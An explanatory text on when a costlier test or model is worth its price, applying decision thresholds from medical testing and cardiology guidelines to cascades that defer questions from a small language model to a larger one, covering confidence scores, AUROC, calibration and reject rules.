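Suppose the scan costs 0.10 units, or $2,000, and 200 patients each have a 50 percent probability of illness, the point of greatest uncertainty. Without a scan, the doctor would treat all 200, because 50 percent is far above the action threshold. Scanning them would spare 95 of the 100 healthy people the drug, which saves 23.75 units, but would miss 5 of the ill, which loses 5. The gain is 18.75 units and the scans cost 20, so scanning produces a net loss of about 0.006 units per patient.

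For 200 patients with a 20 percent chance of illness, treating and not treating are equally good without a scan. The scan finds 38 of the 40 who are ill, which gains 38 units, and raises 8 false alarms, which lose 2. Subtracting the same 20 units for the cost of scanning leaves 16 of the 36 units gained, or 0.08 per patient.

A test is worth most when the treatment decision is close, which happens at a 20 percent chance of illness because a missed illness is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. At 50 percent, the doctor does not know whether the patient is ill but has little doubt about giving the drug. The diagnosis is as uncertain at 80 percent as at 20 percent, since the less likely state has a one in five chance in both cases. But before subtracting its price, the scan is worth 0.18 to a patient at 20 percent and 0.0075 to one at 80 percent, a 24-fold difference.

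The gap widens as the two errors become more unequal. Suppose a bank loses $1,000 when it lets a fraudulent payment through and $10 when it blocks an honest one. Its action threshold is about 1 percent. A perfect manual check is worth almost $10 for a payment with a 1 percent chance of fraud and $5 for one with a 50 percent chance. If the check costs $6, the bank should check payments near 1 percent and block those at 50 percent without checking.

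"Defer when uncertain" and "defer when valuable" select the same cases only under two conditions. False positives and false negatives must be equally harmful, which puts the action threshold at 50 percent, and the costlier test must be equally good at detecting and excluding the illness. If only the first condition holds, the rules can disagree. For example, a free test with a sensitivity of 99 percent and a specificity of 80 percent then has a testing interval of about 17 to 99 percent. It is worth using for a person with a 95 percent probability of illness but not for one with a 5 percent probability, although both cases are equally uncertain.

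### The 15-to-85 rule in cardiology

In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) published a rule for patients with suspected stable coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. Doctors were to use non-invasive tests when the probability of disease was between 15 and 85 percent. Below 15 percent they were not to test, and above 85 percent they were to diagnose the disease without these tests. According to Böttcher and Felder, the reasoning was that the tests have a sensitivity and specificity of about 85 percent, so about 15 percent of their results are wrong. If only 10 percent of a group have the disease, a doctor who assumes that none of them have it makes fewer mistakes than the test.

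Böttcher and Felder object that counting mistakes in this way treats a missed case and an unnecessary treatment as equally bad, and that the rule leaves out the cost and harm of the tests. The threshold formulas confirm this, giving exactly 15 and 85 percent when b equals l, the price is zero and the accuracy is 85 percent. If a missed case were four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the interval for the same free test would be 4 to 59 percent. Böttcher and Felder set this ratio at 1.9 in their own analysis of the disease, which gives 8.5 to 75 percent. Testing would then be worthwhile for a patient at 10 percent but not for one at 80 percent.

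The ESC has since revised the rule twice. According to *Validation of European Society of Cardiology pre-test probabilities*, its 2019 guideline kept 15 percent as the level below which doctors could safely skip routine testing, but let them test at their discretion between 5 and 15 percent. The guideline also lowered the estimated probabilities for each patient group, because the earlier estimates had overstated how common the disease was. This moved many people below 15 percent.

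The current ESC guideline, from 2024, has no single testing interval. It recommends computed tomography angiography, a detailed X-ray scan of the heart's arteries, for patients whose estimated probability of disease is above 5 and up to 50 percent, and imaging of how the heart responds to stress or how well blood reaches it for those above 15 and up to 85 percent. For patients between 5 and 15 percent, it also suggests first measuring calcium in the arteries to refine the estimate, as *Impact of using the 2024 ESC Guideline-recommended method* (2025) describes. Above 85 percent, doctors go straight to invasive angiography, in which they pass a catheter to the heart's arteries. Since patients above this upper limit get a costlier test, it is no longer a test-treatment threshold in Pauker and Kassirer's sense.

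Böttcher and Felder give the scan a sensitivity of 93.7 percent and a specificity of 84.7 percent. If doctors act directly on its result, and ignoring its price, the lower limit of 5 percent is right when missing a case is about three times as bad as treating a healthy person. That seems easier to defend than the equal weights of 2013. However, the validation study offers some evidence for a higher limit. Serious heart problems were about as rare in patients between 5 and 15 percent as in those below 5, which the study presents as support for testing only above 15. A test can gain less when such events are rare, but how much less depends on how many of them treatment would have prevented.

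The same study points out that a normal scan can be valuable to some patients as reassurance. The formulas leave this out because they count only a result's effect on treatment. A hospital that wants to include reassurance can subtract its value from the price of the scan.

To apply the cut-offs, doctors also need an estimate of each patient's probability. The 2024 guideline bases this on age, sex, symptoms and risk factors. Gorog (2026) reports in *Great debate* that this model could safely spare up to 45 percent of people further tests, but that it gives numerical estimates only for probabilities up to 45 percent. Above that, doctors have to rely partly on judgment, and it is not entirely clear how they would arrive at an estimate of 85 percent.

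### Where the utilities come from

Somebody has to supply b, l and the price. One way is to calculate them from measured utilities. Suzumura, Jahn and colleagues (2026), in *Decision thresholds for benefit-risk judgments*, describe the usual scale, on which death is 0 and full health is 1, and list several ways of placing a state of health on it:

- In a standard gamble, people choose between living in that state for certain and a treatment that restores full health with some probability but otherwise kills. The probability at which they cannot choose is the utility of the state.
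- In a time trade-off, people say how much time in full health would be as good as a longer time in that state.
- On a visual analogue scale, they mark a point on a line.
- Questionnaires such as EQ-5D ask people to describe their health, and researchers convert the answers with published weights.

Suppose people consider a year with the untreated illness as good as half a year in full health, and a year on the drug, with its side effects, as good as 0.96 of a year in full health. An ill person then gains 0.46 of a healthy year from treatment, and a healthy person loses 0.04. The example's $20,000 benefit and $5,000 loss are based on these figures.

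A similar question can give the price of a test. Böttcher and Felder cite a urologist who would do no more than 10 ultrasound examinations to find one cancer, even if ultrasound were a perfect test. They infer that one examination costs a tenth of the benefit of finding a cancer, which is equivalent to the price of 0.10 in the table above.

It is often easier to ask how many unnecessary treatments are as bad as one missed case than to ask for each utility. With an action threshold of p, one missed case is treated as being as bad as (1 − p) / p unnecessary treatments. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* uses this conversion. At a threshold of 20 percent, one missed case is as bad as 4 unnecessary treatments, and at 5 percent it is as bad as 19.

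Researchers can also infer thresholds from what doctors do. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, clinicians judged written cases, and their decisions implied a test threshold of 23.7 percent and a treatment threshold of 62.8 percent. Given the test's accuracy, one can use these two thresholds to calculate the action threshold and test cost that would produce them. If the flu test were as accurate as the scan, these clinicians would be acting as though the action threshold were about 40 percent and the test's cost were a fifth of the benefit of treating a flu patient.

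Calculated and observed thresholds can differ widely. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda who put their own threshold for treating tuberculosis at 52.5 percent. The threshold calculated from the same people's estimates of the risks was 2.8 percent. At 2.8 percent, treating 35 people without tuberculosis is about as bad as missing one person who has it, while at 52.5 percent treating even one person without it is slightly worse than missing one who has it. With a free test as accurate as the scan, the testing interval would be about 0.15 to 35 percent for the lower threshold and 5.5 to 95 percent for the higher one. A patient with a 50 percent probability of disease would therefore get the drug without a test under the lower threshold, but would be tested first under the higher one.

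De Rooij and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Clinicians seem to find a death caused by an unnecessary drug worse than a death from a disease they failed to treat. They may also misjudge rare events, or be influenced by the pressure on clinics with few resources.

Whether to trust the calculation depends on which of these reasons should count. A misjudged risk is an error, and the calculation corrects it. When drugs or staff are short, treating one patient can harm others, so a calculation that leaves this out gives too low a threshold. Regret is harder to classify. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) includes it by having the decision maker mark on two scales how much they would regret failing to treat an ill person and treating a healthy one. Marks of 80 and 20 give a threshold of 20 percent, and equal marks give 50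 percent. This describes how doctors decide and explains why two doctors with the same evidence make different treatment decisions. But a hospital writing a rule for its patients has good reason to ask about their regret instead of the doctor's, since the patients bear both kinds of harm.

No method is generally accepted. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) tried out a way to reach a threshold by group consensus. They write that few existing methods give satisfactory results or are widely used in practice. Suzumura and colleagues describe guidance for a related task, deciding how large a treatment's effect must be to count as small, moderate or large. The guidance encourages panels both to calculate their thresholds and to ask experts for them, and requires panels to explain any large difference between the two results.

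### Reporting advice when people disagree

When people cannot agree on the utilities, an analyst can turn the calculation around. The analyst fixes the patient's probability of illness and finds the range of action thresholds for which the scan is worth its price. Böttcher and Felder give the two ends of this range:

lowest ρ = [p × (1 − Se) + lᴰˣ/b] / [p × (1 − Se) + (1 − p) × Sp + lᴰˣ/b]

highest ρ = [p × Se − lᴰˣ/b] / [p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) − lᴰˣ/b]

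They write that the range widens as the test becomes costlier, but their formulas show it narrowing. At a price of 0.10, the example gives:

| Probability of illness | Advice if the action threshold is 20 percent | Action thresholds for which a scan is worth its price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | do not scan | none |
| 20 percent | scan | 13 to 69 percent |
| 50 percent | do not scan | 21 to 94 percent |
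| 90 percent | do not scan | 60 to 99 percent |

The advice for the patient at 20 percent holds whether a missed illness is less than half as bad as an unnecessary treatment or about seven times as bad. The patient at 10 percent should not have the scan at this price, whatever the ratio. The advice for the patient at 50 percent reverses if a missed illness is 3.8 times as bad instead of 4. Because that advice is so sensitive to the ratio and the loss from a wrong choice is small, a hospital could reasonably leave the decision to the patient. Decision curves, covered later, apply the same idea to a whole policy.

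These ranges assume that the price is a tenth of b. If people disagree about b, that fraction changes, and the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each value of b. Bisoffi and colleagues did this for malaria, valuing a death averted at €525 as well as at €3,150. At €525, the €2 drug was not worth giving to an adult even when malaria was certain, so no test to guide its use could have been worth buying.

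## Finding a signal that predicts when the costlier test will help

The cut-offs in the hospital example assume that the doctor knows each patient's probability of illness and that the scan is equally accurate for everyone. When a firm can pass customers' questions from a small language model to a larger one, it usually does not know how likely the small model's answer is to be right, and the larger model usually handles some questions much better than others. The firm therefore needs a score that it can compute for each question before paying for the larger model and that indicates how much the larger model would help.

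### Three things a score can predict

Suppose the firm tries both models on 100 questions. Both models answer 60 correctly, only the larger model answers another 20 correctly, and neither answers the last 20 correctly. The small model is right 60 percent of the time and the larger one 80 percent. A score could try to predict any of three events:

| Event that the score predicts perfectly | Questions deferred | Accuracy after deferral |
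|---|---|---|
| The small model is wrong | 40 | 80 percent |
| The larger model is right | 80 | 80 percent |
| The larger model corrects a wrong answer | 20 | 80 percent |

Deferring when the small model is predicted to be wrong wastes 20 calls on questions that neither model can answer, while deferring when the larger model is predicted to be right wastes 60 on questions the small model had already answered correctly. Deferral raises accuracy only through the rescues described earlier, where the larger model corrects a wrong answer, and lowers it through harms, where the larger model overturns a right one.

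The same distinction applies to the patients at 10 and 90 percent. Without a scan, the best plan is wrong for one in ten patients in each group, so a score that predicted errors would rank the groups equally. But the scan is useful only for the patients at 10 percent.

Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, found that low confidence can predict a model's errors without predicting that a second model will do better. The task was to classify the sentiment that Slovenian news articles express towards a given person or organization. Their main model was wrong on 90 of the 216 predictions in which it was least confident (a tenth of the total), an error rate of 42 percent against 20 percent overall. Replacing these 216 predictions with a second model's corrected 24 errors but introduced 59 new ones. When a language model reconsidered the same predictions, it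 corrected 11 errors and introduced 9.

The second model was weaker overall on those articles, but a weaker model can still help. On English political news, the language model alone scored 5.5 points lower than the main model, on a scale that averages performance over the sentiment classes. Using it to recheck the least confident tenth of the main model's predictions still raised the score by 1.3 points.

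A firm also has to decide how to measure the benefit of using a costlier model. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, compared two measures on 9,000 test examples in 15 African languages: the increase in the probability given to the right answer when a costlier model replaced a cheaper one, and the change in whether the answer was right. The correlation between them was only 0.655. A statistic computed from a model's internal representations predicted the increase in probability but not the change in correctness, while the cheaper model's confidence predicted the change in correctness but not the increase in probability. If users see only the answer, a score that predicts the increase in probability can be statistically strong but useless. None of the signals Ogunade tried made selective deferral preferable to always using the costlier model, although perfect knowledge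 of the benefit would have given 11 points more accuracy for 60 percent of the computation.

### When the cheaper model's confidence is enough

The most common score is the cheaper model's confidence, such as the probability it gives its own answer. This score contains no information about the costlier model. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when that missing information matters.

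Let P₁ be the probability that the small model is right on a particular question, P₂ the probability that the larger one is right, and c the price of calling the larger model, in units where a right answer is worth 1. Keeping the small model's answer has an expected loss of 1 − P₁. Deferring has an expected loss of 1 − P₂ + c. The best rule is therefore to defer when:

P₂ − P₁ > c

A wrong decision costs the difference between the two sides, so mistakes about questions near the break-even point do little damage.

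Suppose c is 0.10. On one question, the small model has a 40 percent chance of being right and the larger one 45 percent. On another, the chances are 60 and 95 percent. The firm should keep the small model's answer to the first question, where deferral gains only 5 points, and defer the second, where it gains 35. A rule based on confidence would defer the first question before the second.

Confidence gives the best possible trade-off between accuracy and deferral rate if ranking questions by P₁ gives the same order as ranking them by P₁ − P₂. This holds when the larger model is equally accurate on every question. If P₂ is always 90 percent, the gain from deferring is 90 percent minus P₁, so it is largest for the least confident answers. The condition also holds if P₂ falls on harder questions, as long as it falls more slowly than P₁. If P₁ drops from 90 to 40 percent while P₂ drops from 95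 to 70, the gain rises from 5 points to 30.

This condition fails when the larger model is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues used a small image classifier trained on all the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and a larger one trained on every dog photograph but only 2 or 4 percent of the others. Deferring when the small model had low confidence sent the larger model many non-dog photographs, which it classified poorly. A rule that also used the larger model's confidence was much more accurate at the same deferral rate. When the larger model had trained on all the photographs, this rule was little better than using the small model's confidence alone.

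A real system cannot use the larger model's confidence to decide whether to call it. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead ran both models on a set of labeled images and trained a very small neural network to predict the benefit of calling the larger model from the small model's output alone. These learned rules worked better than using the small model's confidence when the larger model was a specialist. They also worked better when both models had trained on few examples of some categories but were tested on all categories equally often, because the larger model handled the rare categories better.

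Learned rules have two weaknesses. The network can memorize its training examples, as one learned rule did when the specialist had seen 8 percent of the non-dog photographs. Also, if nothing in the small model's output indicates where the larger one succeeds, the network can do no better than predict the same accuracy for the larger model in every case, which amounts to deferring by confidence. Inputs besides the small model's output might help. In Ogunade's study, the largest model was 14.5 points more accurate than a mid-sized one in Amharic and 22 points less accurate in Igbo, so the language of a question can help predict which model should answer it.

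### How much a score gains over random deferral

Bouchard derived an identity that shows how much is gained by using a score to decide when to defer, and why a score that detects errors well may still gain little. The identity uses the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

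In the 100-question example, one score might give the lowest confidence to the 20 rescues and order the other 80 questions at random, while another might give the lowest confidence to the 20 questions that neither model can answer and order the rest at random. Both would have an AUROC of 0.75 for predicting whether the small model is correct, because each puts half of that model's wrong answers at the very bottom and scatters the other half. Deferring the 20 questions with the lowest confidence would raise accuracy from 60 to 80 percent with the first score but leave it at 60 percent with the second. Deferring 20 questions at random would raise it to 64 percent on average.

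The identity measures this difference over all deferral rates from 0 to 100 percent. With π₁ and π₂ for the shares of questions that the small and larger models answer correctly, and A₁ and A₂ for the score's AUROC on each model's correctness, it is:

average gain over random deferral = π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½)

The gain is larger when a score separates the small model's right answers from its wrong ones, and smaller when it does the same for the larger model. The factor π(1 − π) gives each term more weight when the model is right about half the time. For both scores in the example, the first term is 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06. The rescue score has an AUROC of 0.375 for the larger model, so its gain is 0.06 + 0.02, or 8 percentage points. The other score has an AUROC of 1 for the larger model, because all of that model's errors have the lowest scores, so its gain is 0.06 − 0.08, a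 loss of 2 points.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Rank the questions from 0 for the least confident to 1 for the most. A question at rank r is among those deferred at a share 1 − r of all deferral rates, while random deferral would include it half the time. The score therefore defers it ½ − r more often than chance.
2. Each extra deferral changes accuracy by the larger model's correctness minus the small one's, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Averaging this change times ½ − r over all questions gives the covariance of rank with the small model's correctness, minus its covariance with the larger model's. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.
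3. The average rank of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by exactly the AUROC minus ½. Multiplying by π(1 − π) turns this difference into the covariance.

The same steps work for rescues and harms. Here h is the share of questions on which deferral does harm, q is the share on which it rescues, and A_h and A_q are the score's AUROCs for those two events. The gain is also h(1 − h)(A_h − ½) − q(1 − q)(A_q − ½). A good score therefore gives high confidence to correct answers that the larger model would replace with wrong ones, and low confidence to wrong answers that it would correct.

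### Why shared difficulty reduces the gain

Some questions are hard for every model. Both the small model and the larger one may get an obscure historical date wrong, and the small model's confidence is rightly low. A score that mainly reflects this shared difficulty has a high AUROC for both models, so the two terms of the identity largely cancel. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise notes that when one model checks another's judgments in a cascade, escalation cannot fix an error that both judges make, and that the errors of different language models are substantially correlated.

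Bouchard tested the effect with artificial scores on five sets of questions: MMLU (academic subjects), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual answers), MATH (mathematics problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Each score predicted whether the answering model was correct with an AUROC of 0.9. Some scores depended only on that model's correctness plus random noise. Others also reflected general difficulty, measured by how many of seven other models got the question wrong. The table compares scores with no difficulty component to scores with the largest one that still allowed an AUROC of 0.9.

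| Benchmark | AUROC for the later answer, no difficulty | AUROC for the later answer, most difficulty | Gain over random, no difficulty | Gain over random, most difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.68 | 0.89 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.91 | 5.7 points | 2.0 points |
| MATH | 0.67 | 0.93 | 3.9 points | −1.1 points |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.79 | 3.2 points | −1.8 points |
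| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 | 0.89 | 5.3 points | −0.1 points |

All these scores detect the first model's errors equally well, yet on three of the benchmarks the difficulty-based scores did worse than random deferral. An AUROC for errors is therefore weak evidence that a cascade will work unless it comes with the matching figure for the costlier model, though developers often cite it as evidence. Anyone with both models' answers to a few hundred labeled questions can calculate both figures.

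### Bouchard's cascades with real scores

The main experiment used real scores and a pool of eight language models, from the cheap Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o. Bouchard used half of each benchmark's questions to choose the models and thresholds and the other half to measure accuracy, repeating this for 50 random splits and 500 budgets. Five of the nine scores came directly from the probabilities a model gives to the words, or parts of words, in its answer. Two others came from regressions that predicted whether the current model was right, and the last two from regressions that predicted how much the next model would improve on it.

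Averaged over budgets, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget. Part of this gain comes from spending more of the budget rather than from deferring the right questions, because a cascade can use up a budget that falls between the prices of two models, while a single model leaves some of it unspent. On SimpleQA, the cascades using one of the word-probability scores gained the most, 8.2 points, but they also spent more than the single model, by an average of 60 percent of the budget. By the identity, that score's average gain over random deferral was only about 1.2 points. The seven confidence-based scores had AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.50 for finding rescues on this benchmark, no better than guessing.

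Two of the regressions used the same numerical summary of the question and answer but predicted different things. Predicting the improvement instead of the current model's correctness added 1.3 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks and made almost no difference on MMLU. When the inputs were only word probabilities, changing the target added at most 0.6 points, perhaps because those probabilities contain little information about the next model.

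Allowing more than two models seldom helped. Across nine scores, five benchmarks and limits of three, four or five models, it failed to improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, including 38 of the 45 with a limit of three. The largest improvement was 0.43 points. Results with artificial scores suggest that shared difficulty is one reason. When these scores depended only on each model's own correctness and had an AUROC of 0.9, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four benchmarks, but this gain disappeared when the scores included as much shared difficulty as possible. The real scores were also less accurate, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.80 for the first model's correctness in two-model cascades.

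### Calibration

A firm that defers a fixed 10 percent of its questions needs only a ranking of them, but it needs accurate probabilities to compare the benefit of deferring with the price. Suppose the larger model is right 93 percent of the time on any question, a right answer is worth $1, and a call costs 10 cents. The firm should then defer when the small model's chance of error exceeds 17 percent. If the score is 20 percent on questions where the small model is actually wrong 5 percent of the time, the firm will defer them and pay 10 cents each for less accurate answers.

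A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among answers given a 20 percent chance of error, about 20 percent are wrong. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by grouping cases with similar stated probabilities, finding the gap between the average probability and the actual frequency in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUROC measures. A score that gives every question the overall error rate is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every probability in a calibrated score makes it miscalibrated without changing its AUROC.

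Isotonic regression is a common way to calibrate a score using labeled cases. It assumes only that the chance of error never falls as the score rises. Suppose a firm sorts 400 questions by the small model's uncertainty into four groups of 100, and finds 2, 10, 6 and 30 errors. The drop from 10 to 6 contradicts the assumption, so the method averages the middle two groups, giving calibrated error probabilities of 2, 8, 8 and 30 percent. The full method starts from individual cases and keeps merging neighbors until no drops remain. Temperature scaling is a simpler alternative that adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number, making them more or less extreme.

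Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, applied isotonic regression to a service that extracts camera settings and similar details from people's photo searches. Half of the 75,000 labeled queries served as the test set. The uncertainty score was based on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely words at each step of the small model's answer. Isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.08. Kotte reports that the cascade cost 31 percent less than using the larger model for every query, at an F1 of 0.91. F1 measures accuracy, penalizing both missed and wrong details.

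The cascade cost less than the larger model alone, but its F1 was slightly below the larger model's 0.932. The saving is also smaller than reported, because Kotte's cost formula counts only the larger model's cost for a deferred query, although the small model must answer every query to produce the score. The reported cost of 2.08, where the small model costs 1 and the larger 3.02, implies that the cascade deferred about 53 percent of queries. Adding the small model's cost for those queries raises the total to about 2.61, a saving of 13 percent over the larger model alone.

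Isotonic regression may tie two cases but never reverses their order, so a threshold on the raw score, tuned on the same data to reach the same F1, would defer almost exactly the same queries. This weakens Kotte's conclusion that calibration is the part of the system most worth engineering. The competing methods either used a different score or chose their threshold differently, which could account for their higher costs. Calibration does make the threshold meaningful as a probability, so the firm can recalculate it when prices change.

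The cascade also benefited from a larger model that was almost as accurate on deferred queries (0.928) as on all queries (0.932). This is close to the case in which Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that the small model's chance of error is enough to decide when to defer.

### When the confidence score is uninformative

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades that grade high-school students' conversations with an AI system about mathematics problems. The 2,100 decisions were each about whether a student had met a criterion, and the majority view of three experts served as the right answer. The small model gave each decision with a probability that the decision was correct, which added almost nothing to the cost. Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold for this probability that kept agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, within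 0.02 of the larger model's, if there was one. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Model family | AUROC of the small model's confidence | Deferral rate | Kappa: small model, cascade, larger model | Cost saved against the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.857 | 7 percent | 0.783, 0.802, 0.819 | 76 percent |
| GPT | 0.757 | 47 percent | 0.677, 0.763, 0.770 | 49 percent |
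| Gemini | 0.678 | 13 percent | 0.740, 0.783, 0.810 | 81 percent |

The Claude and GPT cascades showed no statistically detectable loss of agreement compared with their larger models, but the Gemini cascade lost 0.026 (95 percent confidence interval 0.010 to 0.042). The small Gemini model produced only three confidence values, nearly always close to 100 percent. That leaves at most two thresholds between deferring nothing and deferring everything, so the system cannot spend a little more to gain a little more accuracy.

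The Claude cascade's loss was 0.017, but its interval extends to 0.039, so the data do not show that it did much better than Gemini's. Even with its poor score, the Gemini cascade closed about 60 percent of the gap between its small and larger models. The GPT cascade's high deferral rate is more likely due to the large accuracy gap between its small and larger models than to underconfidence, which Burleigh links it to. The accuracy gap meant that the cascade had to defer many decisions to come within 0.02, whereas a threshold tuned on the data adjusts for confidence that is uniformly too low.

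### Uncertainty that no test can remove

The three experts disagreed on 213 of Burleigh's 2,100 decisions. All three small models were less confident on these, so a confidence threshold will tend to defer them. But when experts disagree about whether a student met the criterion, a larger model has no clear right answer to find. On the decisions the Claude cascade deferred, the larger model's kappa was 0.471, far below its 0.819 overall, though still above the small model's 0.211.

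Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, split the small model's expected loss into an irreducible part, which would remain even if one knew the true probabilities, and a reducible part, which comes from the small model's ignorance of them. If p is the true probability that an expert would pass a student, and m is the small model's estimate of it, the expected squared error is:

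p(1 − p) + (p − m)²

The first term is irreducible and the second is reducible. Suppose the small model gives a 50 percent probability to two kinds of conversation. Some are borderline, and experts would split evenly on each one. The others are clear, half of them passes and half failures, but the small model cannot distinguish the passes from the failures. The 50 percent is calibrated for both kinds, with an expected squared error of 0.25. That error is all irreducible on the borderline conversations and all reducible on the clear ones, so a larger model that predicted the true probabilities would eliminate it only on the clear ones.

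Deferring incurs the irreducible loss plus the price of the call, while keeping the small model's answer incurs the irreducible loss plus the reducible loss. Deferral is therefore better only if the reducible loss exceeds the price. If the irreducible loss is high, it may be best for the system to do neither and abstain.

Separating the two kinds of loss takes several independent labels per case, because with a single label, half of each group would get a pass. Two experts would disagree on half the borderline conversations and on none of the clear ones. Peale and colleagues collect cases for which the small model makes similar predictions, and use the spread of the labels on those cases to estimate both parts of the loss.

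To create irreducible error, Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 out of 100 categories. Neither model could learn those categories, so deferring images from them to the large model because the small model's confidence was low didn't help. The learned rules avoided many of these useless deferrals by keeping the small model's answer when its confidence was extremely low.

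It is less clear how often this matters in practice. On artificial data, Peale and colleagues' method clearly beat a rule that deferred whenever total uncertainty was high. On three real datasets with many human labels per case, it did much better than that rule while the small models were badly calibrated, but most of the advantage disappeared once they were calibrated. In those datasets, total and irreducible loss rose and fell together across the groups of similar predictions, so ranking by total uncertainty was nearly as good. Calibration could change the ranking of cases because Peale and colleagues calibrated each predicted category separately, whereas a single isotonic regression keeps the original order.

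Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on what the costlier test can observe. A larger language model receives the same question as the small one. If a customer asks whether a part will fit and does not name the machine, more computation will not settle the answer. A scan observes something that the blood test did not measure, so it can resolve uncertainty that would remain even after a perfect reading of the blood test. The firm can get new information in the same way by asking the customer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that AI systems cannot resolve a truly ambiguous request by looking things up, and that asking users for facts they may not know only uses up their patience.

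## Setting the deferral rule under a price, a budget or an error limit

Once a firm has a usable signal, the best cut-off for deferral depends on whether the firm pays for each call to the larger model, can make only a fixed number of calls, or has to keep errors below a limit. A firm that could instead send every question straight to the larger model should first check whether any cut-off would do better than that.

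### Whether any cut-off can beat acquire-all

Ahuja (2026), in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, derives this check from two requirements, one on cost and one on quality. Because a cascade runs the small model on every question, it is cheaper than sending everything to the larger model only if:

deferral rate < 1 − (cost of the small model / cost of the larger model)

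In Kotte's photo-search service, this ratio was 0.33, so the cascade had to defer less than 67 percent of queries to produce a saving, and it deferred about 53 percent. For the two Qwen models that Wang and colleagues timed, the ratio was 0.65, so a cascade of the two saves time only if it defers less than 35 percent of questions.

The cascade also has to defer enough questions to keep its accuracy close to the larger model's. In Ahuja's example, the small model is wrong on 40 percent of questions and the larger one on 5 percent, and the firm tolerates an error rate 2 points above the larger model's. Out of 100 questions, the cascade may get 7 wrong instead of the small model's 40, so deferral has to remove 33 errors.

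- With a worthless signal, the deferred questions are a random sample. Each deferral replaces a 40 percent chance of error with a 5 percent chance and so removes 0.35 errors on average. The firm has to defer 33 / 0.35, or 94.3 questions.
- With a perfect signal, the firm defers only questions that the small model got wrong. Each deferral removes 0.95 errors, so 34.7 deferrals are enough.

Putting the two requirements together, a cascade with a worthless signal saves money only if the small model costs less than 5.7 percent as much as the larger one. With a perfect signal, the small model can cost up to 65.3 percent as much, and above that no signal can make the cascade worthwhile. Between these limits, the result depends on the signal. With q for the small model's accuracy, u for the larger model's error rate and δ for the extra error allowed, the limits on the cost ratio are:

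worthless signal: δ / (1 − q − u)

perfect signal: 1 − (1 − q − u − δ) / (1 − u)

The lower limit holds for any signal at least as good as chance. Some signals are worse than chance, like the scores in Bouchard's experiments that mostly reflected how hard a question was. Ahuja also assumes that the larger model is as accurate on deferred questions as on the rest, and notes that the limits are tighter if it is not. For example, if all 5 of the larger model's errors fell among the 40 questions that the small model gets wrong, each well-chosen deferral would remove only 0.875 errors on average, and the upper limit would fall from 65 to 62 percent.

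Paying for a better signal can use up the saving. Self-consistency, a common method, means asking the small model the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agree. Suppose a call to the larger model costs 30 times as much as a call to the small one, and the firm defers half its questions. With one answer per question, the cascade costs 53 percent as much as the larger model alone. With ten answers it costs 83 percent, unless the better signal also lets the firm defer less. With 20 answers, sampling alone costs 67 percent as much as the larger model, and in Ahuja's example even a perfect signal would not save money. If the larger model costs only three times as much as the small one, even two answers per question would use up the saving.

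Running the small model once more costs almost nothing on computers the firm already owns, so the cost requirement is easy to meet. The firm's savings then depend on how good the signal is, because a worthless one still sends 94 of every 100 questions to the larger model. A hospital that would give everyone the blood test anyway is in the same position.

### Deferring at a price

When each deferral has a price, the rule is to defer if the value of the costlier test's result exceeds that price. The testing interval is based on the same rule.

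Chow's rule of 1970 covers the simplest setting, in which a system answers yes, answers no or rejects the case. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a loss of c. If the probability of yes is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for answering yes and p for answering no, so rejecting is best when both exceed c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers yes when p is above 80 percent, answers no when p is below 20 percent and rejects everything in between.

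The threshold formulas give the same two cut-offs as Chow's rule when the costlier test is perfect, its price is c, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Chow's rule therefore suits a system that defers to something that is never wrong. If the costlier test is wrong 5 percent of the time on every case, the expected loss from deferring rises from 0.2 to 0.25, and the system should defer only when the probability is between 25 and 75 percent. If the costlier test's accuracy varies from case to case, the system has to compare the two tests' chances of being right, as described in the previous section.

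Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of a cut-off a case is on. At c = 0.2, probabilities of 88 and 96 percent lead to the same decision. Errors in the probabilities do matter near the cut-offs, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when these errors are large and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

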